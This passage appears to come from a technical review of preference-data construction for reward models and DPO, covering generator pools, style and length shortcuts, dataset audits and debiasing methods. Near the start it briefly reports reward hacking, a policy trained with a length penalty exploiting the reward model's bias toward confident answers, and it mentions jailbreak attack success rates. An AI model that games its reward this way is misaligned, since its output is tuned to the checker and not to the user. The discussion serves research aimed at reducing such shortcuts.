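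Penalizing a partly useful feature, such as length, as if it were only a shortcut can also do harm. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. In runs without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the shift. The researchers conclude that the model had switched from exploiting the reward model's bias toward long answers to exploiting its bias toward confident ones. Short answers also leave less room for doubts and intermediate steps, which may explain part of the loss in accuracy.

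## Dividing the writing among several generators

A builder who needs better answers for all-bad sets, or worse ones for all-good sets, can divide the writing among several generators. The aim is to make it hard to predict, within every domain, whether an answer won from which generator wrote it. A large pool can still fail at this, for example if the same few generators always win or if each domain has its own generator.

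### How style differences average out

With a fixed pair of generators, every pair of answers teaches the same shortcut, because the same model always wins. In a pool, different pairs can push in different directions. Let p_c be the rate at which the writer of a pair's chosen answer uses some style feature, and p_r the rate for the writer of the rejected answer. Curci and colleagues show that guessing the label from that feature alone is right with probability

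½ + ½ |average of (p_c − p_r)|,

where the average covers all pairs in the dataset. Each difference keeps its sign, so differences in opposite directions cancel. Suppose one model uses headings in 80 percent of its answers and another in 30 percent. If each wins half of the pairs they share, the average difference is 0 and headings predict the label only half of the time. If the model that likes headings wins 80 percent of the pairs, the average difference is 0.3 and the guess is right 65 percent of the time.

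The accuracy drops to one half only if the judge considers quality alone and the feature is unrelated to quality across the pool. For example, Curci and colleagues note that length predicts the label if stronger models write longer answers on average, and they see no obvious reason why a larger pool would help.

Style and quality can also be correlated within one model's answers. If a generator adds headings mainly when it understands the question, a good judge will choose its answers with headings more often than those without, even when both answers in a pair come from that generator. The builder should therefore count how often each style feature appears in the chosen and rejected answers rather than rely on each generator's overall rate.

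### An allocation for one feature

Suppose 30 percent of the weak answers in a dataset have headings. The builder has five generators that could write improved answers, and they use headings in 80, 60, 30, 20 and 10 percent of their answers, an average of 40 percent.

| Who writes | Chosen answers with headings | Rejected answers with headings | Style-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One writer of improved answers, who likes headings | 80% | 30% | 75% |
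| Five writers of improved answers, in equal shares | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| The same five writers in equal shares on both sides | 40% | 40% | 50% |

Using five writers removes most of the bias, but only the last arrangement removes all of it. Small differences like the one remaining in the middle row add up across features. If five independent features each appear in 40 percent of chosen answers and 30 percent of rejected ones, guessing that the answer with more of them was chosen is right about 63 percent of the time.

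Each domain also needs a mix of writers. If the builder gives each of five equally large domains to a different writer, the accuracy over the whole dataset is still 55 percent, but within the domains it is 75, 65, 50, 55 and 60 percent, an average of 61. A reward model can use these larger differences.

### A test with nine generators

Curci and colleagues tested whether more generators help when there is no judge. To decide which answer was better, they ranked nine generators by their average score on math, instruction-following and coding benchmarks, and sorted them into three tiers. The top tier scored between 73 and 79, the middle between 44 and 51, and the bottom between 26 and 37. They couldn't rank by model size because it is a poor guide across families. For example, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters outperforms Qwen1.5 with 4 billion.

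For each prompt, they picked two tiers at random, drew a model from each and labeled the higher tier's answer as chosen. They also tried a smaller pool, in which three models wrote all the chosen answers and four others wrote all the rejected ones. The table shows the change in the trained model's average score on seven benchmarks, in points.

| Trained model | Single pairs (average of five) | Seven generators | Nine generators | Original data, with a judge |
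|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Nine generators worked better than single pairs for three of the four models, but the judged data worked better still. Nearly all the improvement came from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where the four models gained an average of 6.6 points with nine generators and 1.5 with single pairs. Across the other six benchmarks, the average gain was 0.1 points with nine generators and 0.2 with single pairs.

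The experiment also changed the quality gap between writers, not only their number. The tiers averaged about 76, 48 and 31 on the ranking benchmarks, while the two Gemma models in one of the single pairs were only 6 points apart. The wider gap could explain some of the improvement.

The generators were still recognizable in the larger pool. Each style feature probably became a less reliable predictor of the label on its own, but the response from the higher-tier generator always won. A reward model could therefore still fit the data perfectly by recognizing the generators and learning which tier each belonged to.

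### The limit set by win rates

Having a judge pick the weaker model's answer when it is better only partly solves the problem. Suppose one model beats another in 80 percent of the pairs they share, and the judge pays no attention to style. Someone who recognizes which model wrote each answer and always picks the usual winner is right 80 percent of the time. The same is true in a pool of a hundred models if the stronger model in every pairing wins 80 percent of the time. Curci and colleagues don't discuss this arithmetic limit, and their formula, which covers one feature at a time, doesn't capture it.

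Using many generators does little by itself to stop a reward model from scoring answers by which model wrote them. The 23 models that wrote answers for Olmo 3's judged data can form 253 pairings. If all pairings were equally common, each would occur about 490 times in 125,000 pairs. The reward model doesn't even need to learn the pairings separately, since it can learn a single strength score for each writer.

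Still, a judged pool is much safer than a fixed pair. In a fixed pair, the writer predicts every label, while quality predicts only most of them. With an accurate judge, quality is the better predictor, so a reward model fits the data better by recognizing quality than by recognizing writers. The shortcut of recognizing writers matters most where quality is hard to see, as in a long proof or an unfamiliar legal question, because a policy could then raise its reward by imitating the style of the usual winners.

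The builder can weaken the shortcut by balancing wins so that each writer wins about half of its pairs in every domain. If a Bradley-Terry model then uses only the writers' identities, its best fit gives every writer the same score.

One way to balance wins between two models is to discard some of the stronger model's wins. If it won 80 of 100 pairs, keeping only 20 of those wins leaves 40 balanced pairs. But discarding wins at random distorts the near ties. Suppose 16 of the 100 pairs were near ties and each model won 8 of them. Keeping a quarter of the stronger model's wins leaves it with about 2 near-tie wins against the weaker model's 8, so the labels favor the weaker model's style when quality is equal. Removing the near ties before balancing the rest works better.

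The builder can balance wins without losing as much data by showing a reference answer to only the weaker model in some pairs. If the stronger model normally wins 80 percent of the time, but only 5 percent when the weaker model has the reference, using the reference in 40 percent of the pairs brings the stronger model's overall win rate to 50 percent.

### Letting one generator write both answers

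If the same generator writes both answers in a pair, knowing which generator wrote an answer doesn't help predict whether it was chosen or rejected. When every candidate for a prompt is bad, the builder can pick one, show the reference to the model that wrote it, and ask that model for a new answer. The new answer becomes the chosen one and the original becomes the rejected one. If several generators do this on different prompts, the dataset contains several styles, but each pair has only one.

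Traces of the reference can still distinguish the preferred responses, and the method doesn't work for generators that can't explain a solution even when given it.

The reward model also learns nothing about comparing answers in different styles from pairs in which one generator wrote both answers, so it seems sensible to add some pairs with two writers. Suppose five generators have all failed on the same 1,000 prompts. Each generator writes 200 guided answers. The builder pairs 100 of these with the generator's own weak answers and the other 100 with weak answers from the other four generators, 25 from each. Every generator then has 200 chosen answers and 200 rejected ones. The builder should repeat this division within each domain.

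This plan combines earlier results, and no experiment has tested it directly. The closest evidence comes from training on a model's own answers without any reference, as in *More is Less*, discussed below.

### Pools in use

In 2024, NVIDIA used a narrower pool of generators for Nemotron-4 340B than *UltraFeedback*, which had mixed model families. Several intermediate versions of NVIDIA's own model answered each prompt, and NVIDIA also made harder comparisons from repeated samples of the best version. Versions of one model are likely to write more alike than models from different companies, so it should be harder to tell which version wrote a response, but the pool also covers fewer styles.

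Olmo 3 and Melikidze and colleagues use broader pools of models. Olmo 3's pool shows that builders may have to choose between a wide quality gap and a set of models that each win about as often as they lose. Its developers put weak models in every candidate set, and these presumably lost most of their comparisons, which made their style a sign of a bad answer. Benchmark scores still rose, so the benefit of the wider quality gap apparently outweighed any harm from the style bias.

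### Choosing the writers and the judge

A useful pool of generators includes several model families for variety in style and more than one size from each for spread in quality, as in *UltraFeedback*. Different sizes of the same family are hard to tell apart, so including them should also make it harder for a reward model to learn which size usually wins.

The writers' strengths should overlap within each domain. An overall ranking isn't enough to check this, because a model that leads in math may lose half of its comparisons in creative writing. The builder should therefore use the pilot batch to record each writer's win rate by domain. If one writer wins almost every comparison in a domain, the builder can pair it with stronger competitors, give its competitors references, or use it less often in that domain.

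Licenses limit the choice of generators. Many commercial models have terms that restrict using their answers to train competing models, and licenses for open models differ in what they allow. The builder should check the terms for each model and record which model wrote each answer, so that one model's answers can be removed later. The record is also needed to measure win rates.

Dividing a fixed number of answers among more models doesn't by itself require more text, but the builder has to set up each model, check its prompt format and remove broken or truncated answers. The largest models usually account for most of the generation cost, so the builder can reserve them for prompts on which smaller models fail even with a reference.

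A judge related to one of the writers can undo a careful allocation. The judge may be the same model as the writer, a model trained on the writer's answers, or a member of the same family. Curci and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem, known as preference leakage. If the judge favors the related writer's answers, the reward model learns that preference, however evenly the builder has divided the writing. Using a judge from outside the writers' families avoids the most obvious form of this. A second judge from another family can help reveal what remains, because if a writer's win rate depends strongly on the judge, one of the judges may be favoring a related model.

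### When a model's own answers work better

*More is Less* is the main evidence that mixing generators can do harm. Wang and colleagues trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO, using different sources of answers to the same 10,000 prompts. In the simplest arrangement, the model being trained wrote several answers and a reward model picked the best and worst. In two others, the reward model picked from the answers of six similar models, including the one being trained, or of eleven models, which were those six plus GPT-4o and four larger open models. In other datasets, a fixed outside source provided the chosen answer and the model being trained provided the rejected one.

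The source of the answers made little difference on general tasks. Llama 3.1 8B's average score on five benchmarks was 0.58 whether the data used its own answers, those of either pool, or GPT-4o's as the chosen answers. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, so they may be poor at detecting changes in how a chatbot writes.

Dividing the writing among several generators mattered a great deal for safety. Wang and colleagues trained the models on answers to safety-related prompts, then gave them 100 harmful requests designed to test their safeguards. They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of answers that GPT-4o placed in the most harmful of five categories.

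| Trained model | Own answers | Pool of six | Pool of eleven | GPT-4o over own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 39 | 25 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 26 | 30 | 56 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3 | 17 | 5 | 52 |
| Qwen2 7B | 27 | 45 | 30 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 40 | 39 | 66 |

With 100 requests, many of the differences between own answers and a pool are within the margin of error. But own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models, and Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern with prompts from another safety dataset. The differences between the pools and the fixed pairing with GPT-4o are much larger. The rates in the last column are the highest even though GPT-4o was also the grader, and a preference for its own style should have lowered them.

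A simpler measure, which counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock refusal phrase, gives a different ranking. By that measure, training on the pool of eleven worked at least as well as training on the model's own answers for every model. For Mistral 7B v0.3, the attack success rate was 12 percent with the pool and 68 percent with the model's own answers. GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better guide to harm, because an answer can be safe without using a stock phrase. But the difference between the two measures suggests that training on the pool changed how the models refused as well as how often they gave harmful answers.

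Wang and colleagues blame the distance between the chosen and rejected answers. The safest models came from datasets in which a simple classifier could separate the two groups moderately well. Attack success was high when separation was near perfect, which they attribute to shortcuts, while very poor separation may mean the preference signal is too weak. Length and formatting didn't explain the harm, but the controls for them covered only pairs of human-preferred answers and the model's own, so the cause of the smaller difference between the model's own answers and the pools remains open.

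That difference may come mainly from which model wrote the rejected answer rather than from style. When the trained model writes every candidate, the rejected answer is a harmful one that it produces itself, and DPO makes such answers less likely. In a pool of models, the worst answer often comes from another model, so making it less likely may change the trained model's behavior less.

The findings of *More is Less* and of Curci and colleagues agree more than they seem to. In both, pools scored by a judge or reward model worked better than fixed pairings, except on Wang and colleagues' general benchmarks. The sycophancy experiments with Olmo 3 suggest the same.

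The studies don't settle how a pool compares with the trained model's own answers. Li and Khashabi got their best results on everyday requests from an equal mixture of the two, and *Tülu 3* also benefited from adding the model's own answers to a pool. So for DPO, it seems reasonable to routinely include the trained model in the pool, and to rely mainly on its own answers for safety prompts, provided that it gives both safe and unsafe ones. The case for using the model's own answers is weaker when the goal is to train a reward model that will score several policies. Wang and colleagues didn't test that, because they used an existing reward model to choose the answers.

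### Whether different models are different enough

A pool of generators has little value if they all write the same thing, and *Artificial Hivemind* argues that they often do on open-ended requests. It compared 25 models on 100 such requests, using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The average similarity between answers from two different models was between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word. The paper warns that training on several models' answers may bring less diversity than developers expect.

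Yulia Tsvetkov, one of its authors, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2026) that such convergence could lead to "shared blind spots and correlated errors". Correlated errors are the more serious concern for preference data, because when the generators fail on the same prompts, every response in those sets is bad.

In a September 2026 reanalysis, Schaeffer and colleagues object that comparing against answers to unrelated prompts sets too low a baseline for similarity. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. In the original paper's data, same-prompt pairs with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Some convergence remains after this correction, since the original paper's answers exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as those pairs did.

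They also question another of the original paper's statistics. The paper found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about 8 of the 25 models on average, and took this as a sign of convergence. The expected number would be about 22 if the models were completely interchangeable and 1 if they had nothing in common. The figure of 8 is hard to interpret without knowing the number for models that are truly diverse.

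Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the prompt increased variety. When they asked 15 models to write a metaphor as a poet who avoids clichés, the answers became much more varied by their embedding measures. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The number of different ideas didn't clearly rise, and they didn't check whether the answers were still good. Li and Khashabi's results are a reason for caution, because asking for different answers mostly produced worse ones.

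Neither paper compared its results with human answers. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) did, using 390 prompts in 13 languages that at least three people had answered. The average similarity was 0.857 between two samples from one model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two people. Using a second model therefore closed a little over half of the gap between repeated samples from one model and answers from different people. The comparison between different models used only one embedding method. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones, and the researchers checked the effect of length only for repeated samples from one model.

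This dispute is mostly about content, and embeddings are a poor measure of style. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate how similar pairs of answers were in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity correlated moderately with the ratings for meaning (0.42), but its correlation with the ratings for form (0.14) was too weak to distinguish from chance.

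They then compared 18 recent models on 25 measures and found that the models say similar things in different ways. When one model answered the same prompt twice, only one of the two answers used headers in 8 percent of pairs. When the answers came from two different models, this happened in 40 percent of pairs. The type of opening differed in 7 percent of pairs from one model and 32 percent of pairs from different models.

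Some of these differences are growing. Qiu and colleagues followed five model families from 2024 to 2026 and found that the difference between families increased by 85 percent for openings and 169 percent for closings, though the families became more alike in their use of lists. By most measures, each model also became more consistent with itself. The models in each family changed in size and design over those years, so the trends may not have a single cause.

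Using a pool of current models to write preference data adds plenty of variety in style, along with clear signs of which model wrote each response, but less variety in ideas. If the models also tend to make the same mistakes, adding another family may do little to improve a set in which every response is bad, while a reference could still help. A builder who uses embeddings to choose the models may conclude that they are nearly interchangeable, even when a reward model could easily tell them apart.

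## Testing the data and the reward model for style bias

Even when several generators have written the responses, the builder still needs to check that style doesn't predict the labels. Checks on the finished pairs take little work, so they come before any training. Tests of the reward model then show which of the shortcuts in the data it has learned.

### Length differences

The builder starts by counting how often the chosen answer is the longer one, separately for each domain. The chosen answer was longer in about 55 percent of pairs in the judged dataset that Curci and colleagues used, and in more than 80 percent of their Qwen3 and Gemma pairs.

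The builder should also look at the largest differences, because a median may not reflect them. In the unfiltered data for Olmo 3, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the large-over-small pairs.

Equal lengths don't rule out other shortcuts, as the formatting of Curci and colleagues' OLMo 2 answers showed.

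### A classifier that sees only style

Next, the builder trains a small classifier to pick the chosen answer from style features alone. For math answers, the classifier can use the eleven formatting features from the study by Curci and colleagues. Ten record presence or absence, and one counts LaTeX symbols. A logistic regression gives each feature a weight.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used features that suit ordinary prose. One of their classifiers uses only how often each of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", appears in an answer. Another uses the answer's length, number of sentences, average sentence length, punctuation and variety of words.

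For a preference dataset, the procedure has five steps.

1. Drop answers that a token limit cut off, because a missing ending can reveal the writer. Then choose the style features before looking at the labels.
2. Put the two answers of each pair in random order and subtract the second answer's features from the first's. The classifier predicts from these differences which answer won.
3. Divide the prompts into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. All answers to a prompt stay in the same part. Otherwise an answer that occurs in several pairs could appear in both training and testing, which would make the accuracy look too high.
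4. Train a separate classifier for each domain and for each way of producing answers, such as ordinary sampling, adding a weak model or writing from a reference. A single classifier of this kind can't learn that headings win in math and lose in chat.
5. Report the share of pairs it gets right, with the margin of error. This is about three percentage points for 1,000 pairs and ten for 100.

Curci and colleagues reported an AUROC, which also compares chosen and rejected answers to different prompts. Accuracy within pairs is more useful here because the reward model's loss compares only answers to the same prompt.

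High accuracy suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one, because style can correlate with quality. A correct solution may contain more equations than a wrong one because it includes the steps that the wrong one skips. Curci and colleagues argue that a marker the task requires should appear in both answers and therefore not distinguish them. But weaker models sometimes omit a required format, which is a real fault.

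Such figures are hard to interpret, as a benchmark by Ma and colleagues shows. The benchmark tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in every pair. It was shown the user's criteria when writing the chosen answer and told to avoid them when writing the rejected one. The style-only classifiers were right 61 to 65 percent of the time, and Ma and colleagues conclude that style can't reliably identify the chosen answer.

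But that is about as accurate as the six existing reward models tested on the same pairs, which were right 60 to 68 percent of the time. The comparison favors the classifiers, which were trained on the benchmark's own labels. Some of the signal may also be quality, since human raters found the rejected answers slightly less helpful. Still, the result suggests that classifiers can do better than 50 percent even when one writer produces both answers, if the writer gets different instructions for each. Reference-guided answers carry the same risk.

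Pairs of known quality help separate style from quality. If a checker finds both answers correct but the classifier still predicts the judge's choice, the judge is probably rewarding style. If the classifier fails on those pairs and works only when one answer is wrong, the style feature probably correlates with correctness.

Low accuracy doesn't show that the data is unbiased either. The classifier uses only the features on its list, and no feature on such a list would have revealed Olmo 3's tendency to drop correct answers when users object.

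### Wins by generator

The builder then makes a table of wins and losses for each generator in each domain. A generator's reference-guided answers get their own row, because they win far more often than its ordinary ones. The table makes it easy to spot a generator that almost always wins or loses, but it doesn't show how well all these imbalances together predict which answer wins.

To measure that, the builder trains a classifier on the generators' names alone. It fits a strength for each generator in each domain, as in a Bradley-Terry model, and predicts that the stronger generator's answer wins. When one generator wrote both answers, it guesses at random. The builder tests it on held-out prompts, as with the style classifier.

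Generator names alone predict the label with 100 percent accuracy if one generator always writes the preferred answer and another always writes the rejected one. Accuracy is about 50 percent if the generators win equally often. Accuracy in between may only mean that some generators are better, because win rates limit how well names can predict the label in any pool. The names also can't be used to detect style differences between two answers by the same generator. If the names predict the label well and the style features don't, the generators may still be recognizable by traits that the builder didn't include in those features.

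### An audit of 10,000 pairs

In this invented dataset, five generators, A to E, wrote the answers in 10,000 pairs. In 8,800 pairs, a judge chose between ordinary samples. The other 1,200 pairs repair sets in which every answer was bad. Generator A wrote all the chosen answers in these pairs from references, and each of the five generators supplied 240 of the rejected answers.

The style-only classifiers are right on 78 percent of the pairs with a guided answer but only 50.7 percent of the others. The problem is hard to see in the overall result, where they are right on 5,400 pairs, or 54 percent. Splitting the results by domain would give only a hint of it. If 3,600 of the pairs are math, including all the guided ones, the accuracy for math is 60 percent.

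The difference could come from A's habits, from traces of the references or from the higher quality of the guided answers. The 240 pairs in which A wrote both answers help separate these causes, because only A's habits are the same in both.

| Writer of the rejected answer | Pairs | Headings in chosen answers | Headings in rejected answers | Style-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 240 | 80% | 78% | 54% |
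| Generators B to E | 960 | 80% | 18% | 84% |
| All five | 1,200 | 80% | 30% | 78% |

When A wrote both answers, the style classifier's accuracy is within the margin of error of chance, so the cause is mainly A's style rather than the references or the quality of the answers. The names-only classifier's 90 percent accuracy on the guided pairs confirms this. If the style classifier had stayed accurate on A's own pairs, the builder would have changed the writing instructions instead, for example by setting a length or forbidding headings.

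To fix this, the builder divides the guided writing equally among the five generators. Generators B to E each write 240 guided answers, which replace 960 of A's. The builder pairs half of each generator's guided answers with weak answers from the same generator and the other half with weak answers from the other four. Ninety of the new answers fail the quality check, so the builder drops those prompts and keeps 9,910 pairs.

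| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Style-only accuracy, all pairs | 54% | 51% |
| Style-only accuracy, guided pairs | 78% | 55% |
| Names-only accuracy, guided pairs | 90% | 51% |
| Headings in guided chosen answers | 80% | 31% |
| Headings in their rejected answers | 30% | 30% |

The remaining 55 percent accuracy comes from length. In guided pairs whose answers differ by less than a tenth in length, accuracy is 51 percent. The builder reads 50 of the other pairs and finds that the longer answers usually contain a step the weak ones skip. That is a difference in quality, so the builder leaves the difference in length as it is.

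### Testing the trained reward model

The most direct test is to have the reward model score two answers with the same content in different styles. A language model should rewrite both answers, as in the work of Bharadwaj and colleagues, so that traces of rewriting don't favor either one. People then judge the same pairs, because a preference they share with the reward model may be legitimate. Testing five style features, with 100 pairs per feature and three judgments per pair, takes 1,500 human judgments.

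The builder should record the average score difference as well as the share of wins, and compare that difference with the one between right and wrong answers in the same style. If headings add 0.4 points and correctness adds 2.5, headings mostly affect the choice between equally correct answers. If headings add more than correctness, a wrong answer can beat a right one because it has headings.

Ma and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrase every answer in their benchmark, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure. Word overlap between chosen and rejected answers fell from 0.404 to 0.344 on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy of the six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

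This suggests that the reward models didn't depend on exact wording. But a paraphrase can keep an answer's length, layout and level of detail, and Sun and colleagues could still identify the writers of paraphrased answers 91 percent of the time. The average can also stay the same when verdicts flip in opposite directions, so the builder should count how many individual verdicts change.

**Held-out generators.** A reward model that has learned to recognize which model family wrote an answer should do worse on families it has never seen. The builder can test this by training one reward model on data that include a particular family's answers and another on the same number of pairs without them. Both then rank the same test pairs, each with one answer from that family. If the first model is 74 percent accurate and the second 73, recognizing the family hardly matters, but if the second is only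 63 percent accurate, the first probably relied on it.

The test needs to leave out a whole model family, because models in the same family write in much the same way. This requires an extra training run for each family. The test also can't detect a bias toward a style that all the families share, since a reward model that gives higher scores to responses with headings will do the same for the family left out.

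### How current reward models perform

Reward models have improved on tests of style resistance, mainly through better data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and trained on 26 million of them with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. In the first stage, people labeled some pairs, and language models labeled others using similar human-labeled pairs as examples. Over eight rounds, the team searched for new pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong. The second stage expanded the data to tens of millions of pairs without further human labels.

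RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can find the better answer across different styles. The 8-billion-parameter version based on Qwen3 scored 82.6 percent, while an 8-billion-parameter model from the previous Skywork series scored 64.7 percent. The new 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 74.4 percent, higher than the earlier 27-billion-parameter model's 67.6 percent. The two series also use different base models, so the data may not explain the whole improvement.

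Averages like these include many pairs in which style favors the right answer or is neutral. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) tests five reward models on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer always has the more elaborate style. It also introduces Arena-StyleConflict, a test built from 1,000 human votes. In each pair, the voter preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

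| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard part | Hard part, chat only | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 31.5% | 22.9% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 19.1% | 50.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% | 30.5% | 34.1% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% | 32.6% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 16.5% | 20.3% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 78.7 percent on RM-Bench overall but only 31.5 percent on the hard chat pairs. When style and quality conflict in ordinary conversation, it usually ranks responses by style.

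The Arena-StyleConflict scores understate how accurate the reward models are, because the test includes only votes for the shorter answer and some of those votes are mistakes. If the longer answer were better in 60 percent of all pairs voted on and people chose the worse answer 30 percent of the time, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 61 percent of the votes for the shorter answer, though that is still far above 22.9 percent.

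### Controlling length

Olmo 3's developers reduced length bias by filtering the chat and multi-turn parts of their data so that chosen and rejected answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The model's answers became much shorter, and its scores fell on math tests where longer answers help. Staff who tried both versions almost always preferred the shorter answers.

The filter also helped after reinforcement learning, when the length-controlled model outperformed the one that had scored higher after DPO. The developers suspect that the model with shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens available for each answer during reinforcement learning.

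Length can still predict which answer was chosen when the length difference is limited. If every chosen answer were 50 tokens longer, all the pairs would pass the filter and length would still predict every label. Matching fixes this by keeping, within each band of length differences, equal numbers of pairs with a longer chosen answer and pairs with a shorter one. If the chosen answer is longer in 700 of 1,000 pairs, matching discards at least 400 of those 700. In many of the discarded pairs, the chosen answer may be longer because it contains more of what the user needed, so matching suits casual chat better than worked solutions.

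Changing the loss avoids discarding data. Yamamoto and Kawahara tested SamPO, a variant of DPO that compares equal numbers of tokens drawn at random from the two answers. On their questions about long stories, SamPO raised accuracy from 56.2 to 57.3 percent, while their own method for correcting all style differences reached 59.2 percent. As a side effect, SamPO shortened the trained model's answers to the label "Answer" and a letter.

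### Adding pairs in which the biased answer loses

A builder can counter a known bias by adding training pairs that contradict it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had a particular feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature and kept the chosen answer as the winner. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

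Across five features, the share of reward-model verdicts that conflicted with most people's choice fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The average gap between how often reward models and people preferred a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, while scores on a general reward-model benchmark hardly changed.

Conflicts fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. Before training on the new pairs, the reward models had preferred structured responses about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones less often, so the training overcorrected.

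Counting the existing labels gives a first estimate of how many pairs to add. In the Skywork sample, the structured answer won 65.5 percent of the pairs in which only one answer was structured. That is 655 wins and 345 losses per 1,000 such pairs, so after adding 310 pairs in which the structured answer loses, structure would no longer predict the winner. But people also like structure, so the builder should add fewer pairs or none, and has to make the comparison with human judgments before adding any.

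The method needs one rewrite per added pair and another training run. It also creates a small shortcut, because the rewritten answer is always the rejected one. Having the same model rewrite the chosen answer too, without adding the feature, would remove most of that shortcut.

### Reversing pairs that differ only in style

When every chosen answer comes from a reference and every rejected one from the trained model, the builder can use style-debiased DPO, Yamamoto and Kawahara's method described earlier. It reverses the pairs whose rejected answer is factually correct and weights them so that the style effects cancel.

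In the story experiment, ordinary DPO with a lower learning rate barely changed accuracy, which went from 56.2 to 56.5 percent. So part of the damage from ordinary DPO came from too high a learning rate. The reversed labels account for most of the further gain, to 59.2 percent at the best point in the run. Accuracy at the end of the run was 58.0 percent, and the best results from three runs averaged 58.6 percent.

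Judging is the main cost. GPT-5 mini checked more than 50,000 pairs for the stories and 387,000 for the facts that change over time. For the stories, it also needed the source text. With the text, the scoring counted about 33 percent of the rejected answers as wrong, compared with 11 percent without it. Without the text, the method would have reversed about a fifth of the pairs even though the rejected answer probably had an error or missed something important, teaching the model to prefer those answers.

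Reversal can also break the model's ability to stop. All the chosen answers ended the same way, and reversing most pairs made that ending less probable, so early versions repeated a sentence until they reached the length limit. Yamamoto and Kawahara fixed the collapse by leaving the end-of-answer marker out of the loss. At the best point in training, 2.8 percent of answers still reached the limit, and at the end of training 14 percent did.

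The cancellation depends on a constant style difference, so a dataset with several writers would need a separate weight for each combination of writers and domain. If 20 percent of the rejected answers are wrong in one group and 50 percent in another, the weights are 0.25 and 1.

Moya and colleagues proposed an alternative that doesn't require a constant style difference. They give random labels to pairs that differ only in style. These labels penalize the policy for relying on style, but they don't cancel the bias in the other pairs. Yamamoto and Kawahara haven't compared the two methods experimentally.

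### Editing a finished reward model

BiasReducer, the method by Liu, Miao and colleagues, changes only a reward model's last layer. That layer multiplies the model's internal representation of an answer, a list of numbers h, by a list of weights w to produce the score. The method considers seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each one, it finds the direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases. It then removes part of the weights along that direction:

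w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C.

With λ = 1, the new score no longer has a linear relationship with the detected attribute. A larger λ reverses the relationship. For each attribute, the method picks the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points. For a new dataset, it selects up to four edits based on how strongly the scores depend on each attribute and how much each edit changes the scores. This step needs answers but no labels, and 200 examples gave the same selection as the full data 97 percent of the time.

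The table shows average accuracy for the five reward models. One retraining method used general augmented pairs, and the other used rewrites aimed at the same attributes.

| | Original | Retraining, general pairs | Retraining, targeted rewrites | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard part | 52.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

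In the first two tests, the more elaborate answer is always the wrong choice, so a reward model that had come to dislike long, formatted answers would also score well. The limit on lost accuracy guards against this, and training runs provide another check. Qwen3-4B wrote 274 words per answer before reinforcement learning, 331 after training with the original Mistral reward model, and 285 after training with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers at 4.29 out of 10 with the original reward model and 4.53 with the edited one. For a Llama policy, quality was the same with both reward models, but the edited one again led to shorter answers, which were also less sycophantic.

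BiasReducer is the least resource-intensive way to fix a reward model that someone else has trained, once detectors exist for the seven attributes it covers. Building the detectors takes tens of thousands of preference pairs and a set of rewritten answers. The method can't correct biases outside those attributes. It also doesn't apply to a policy trained directly with DPO, because such a policy lacks the layer that BiasReducer edits.

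### Rewriting both answers with one model

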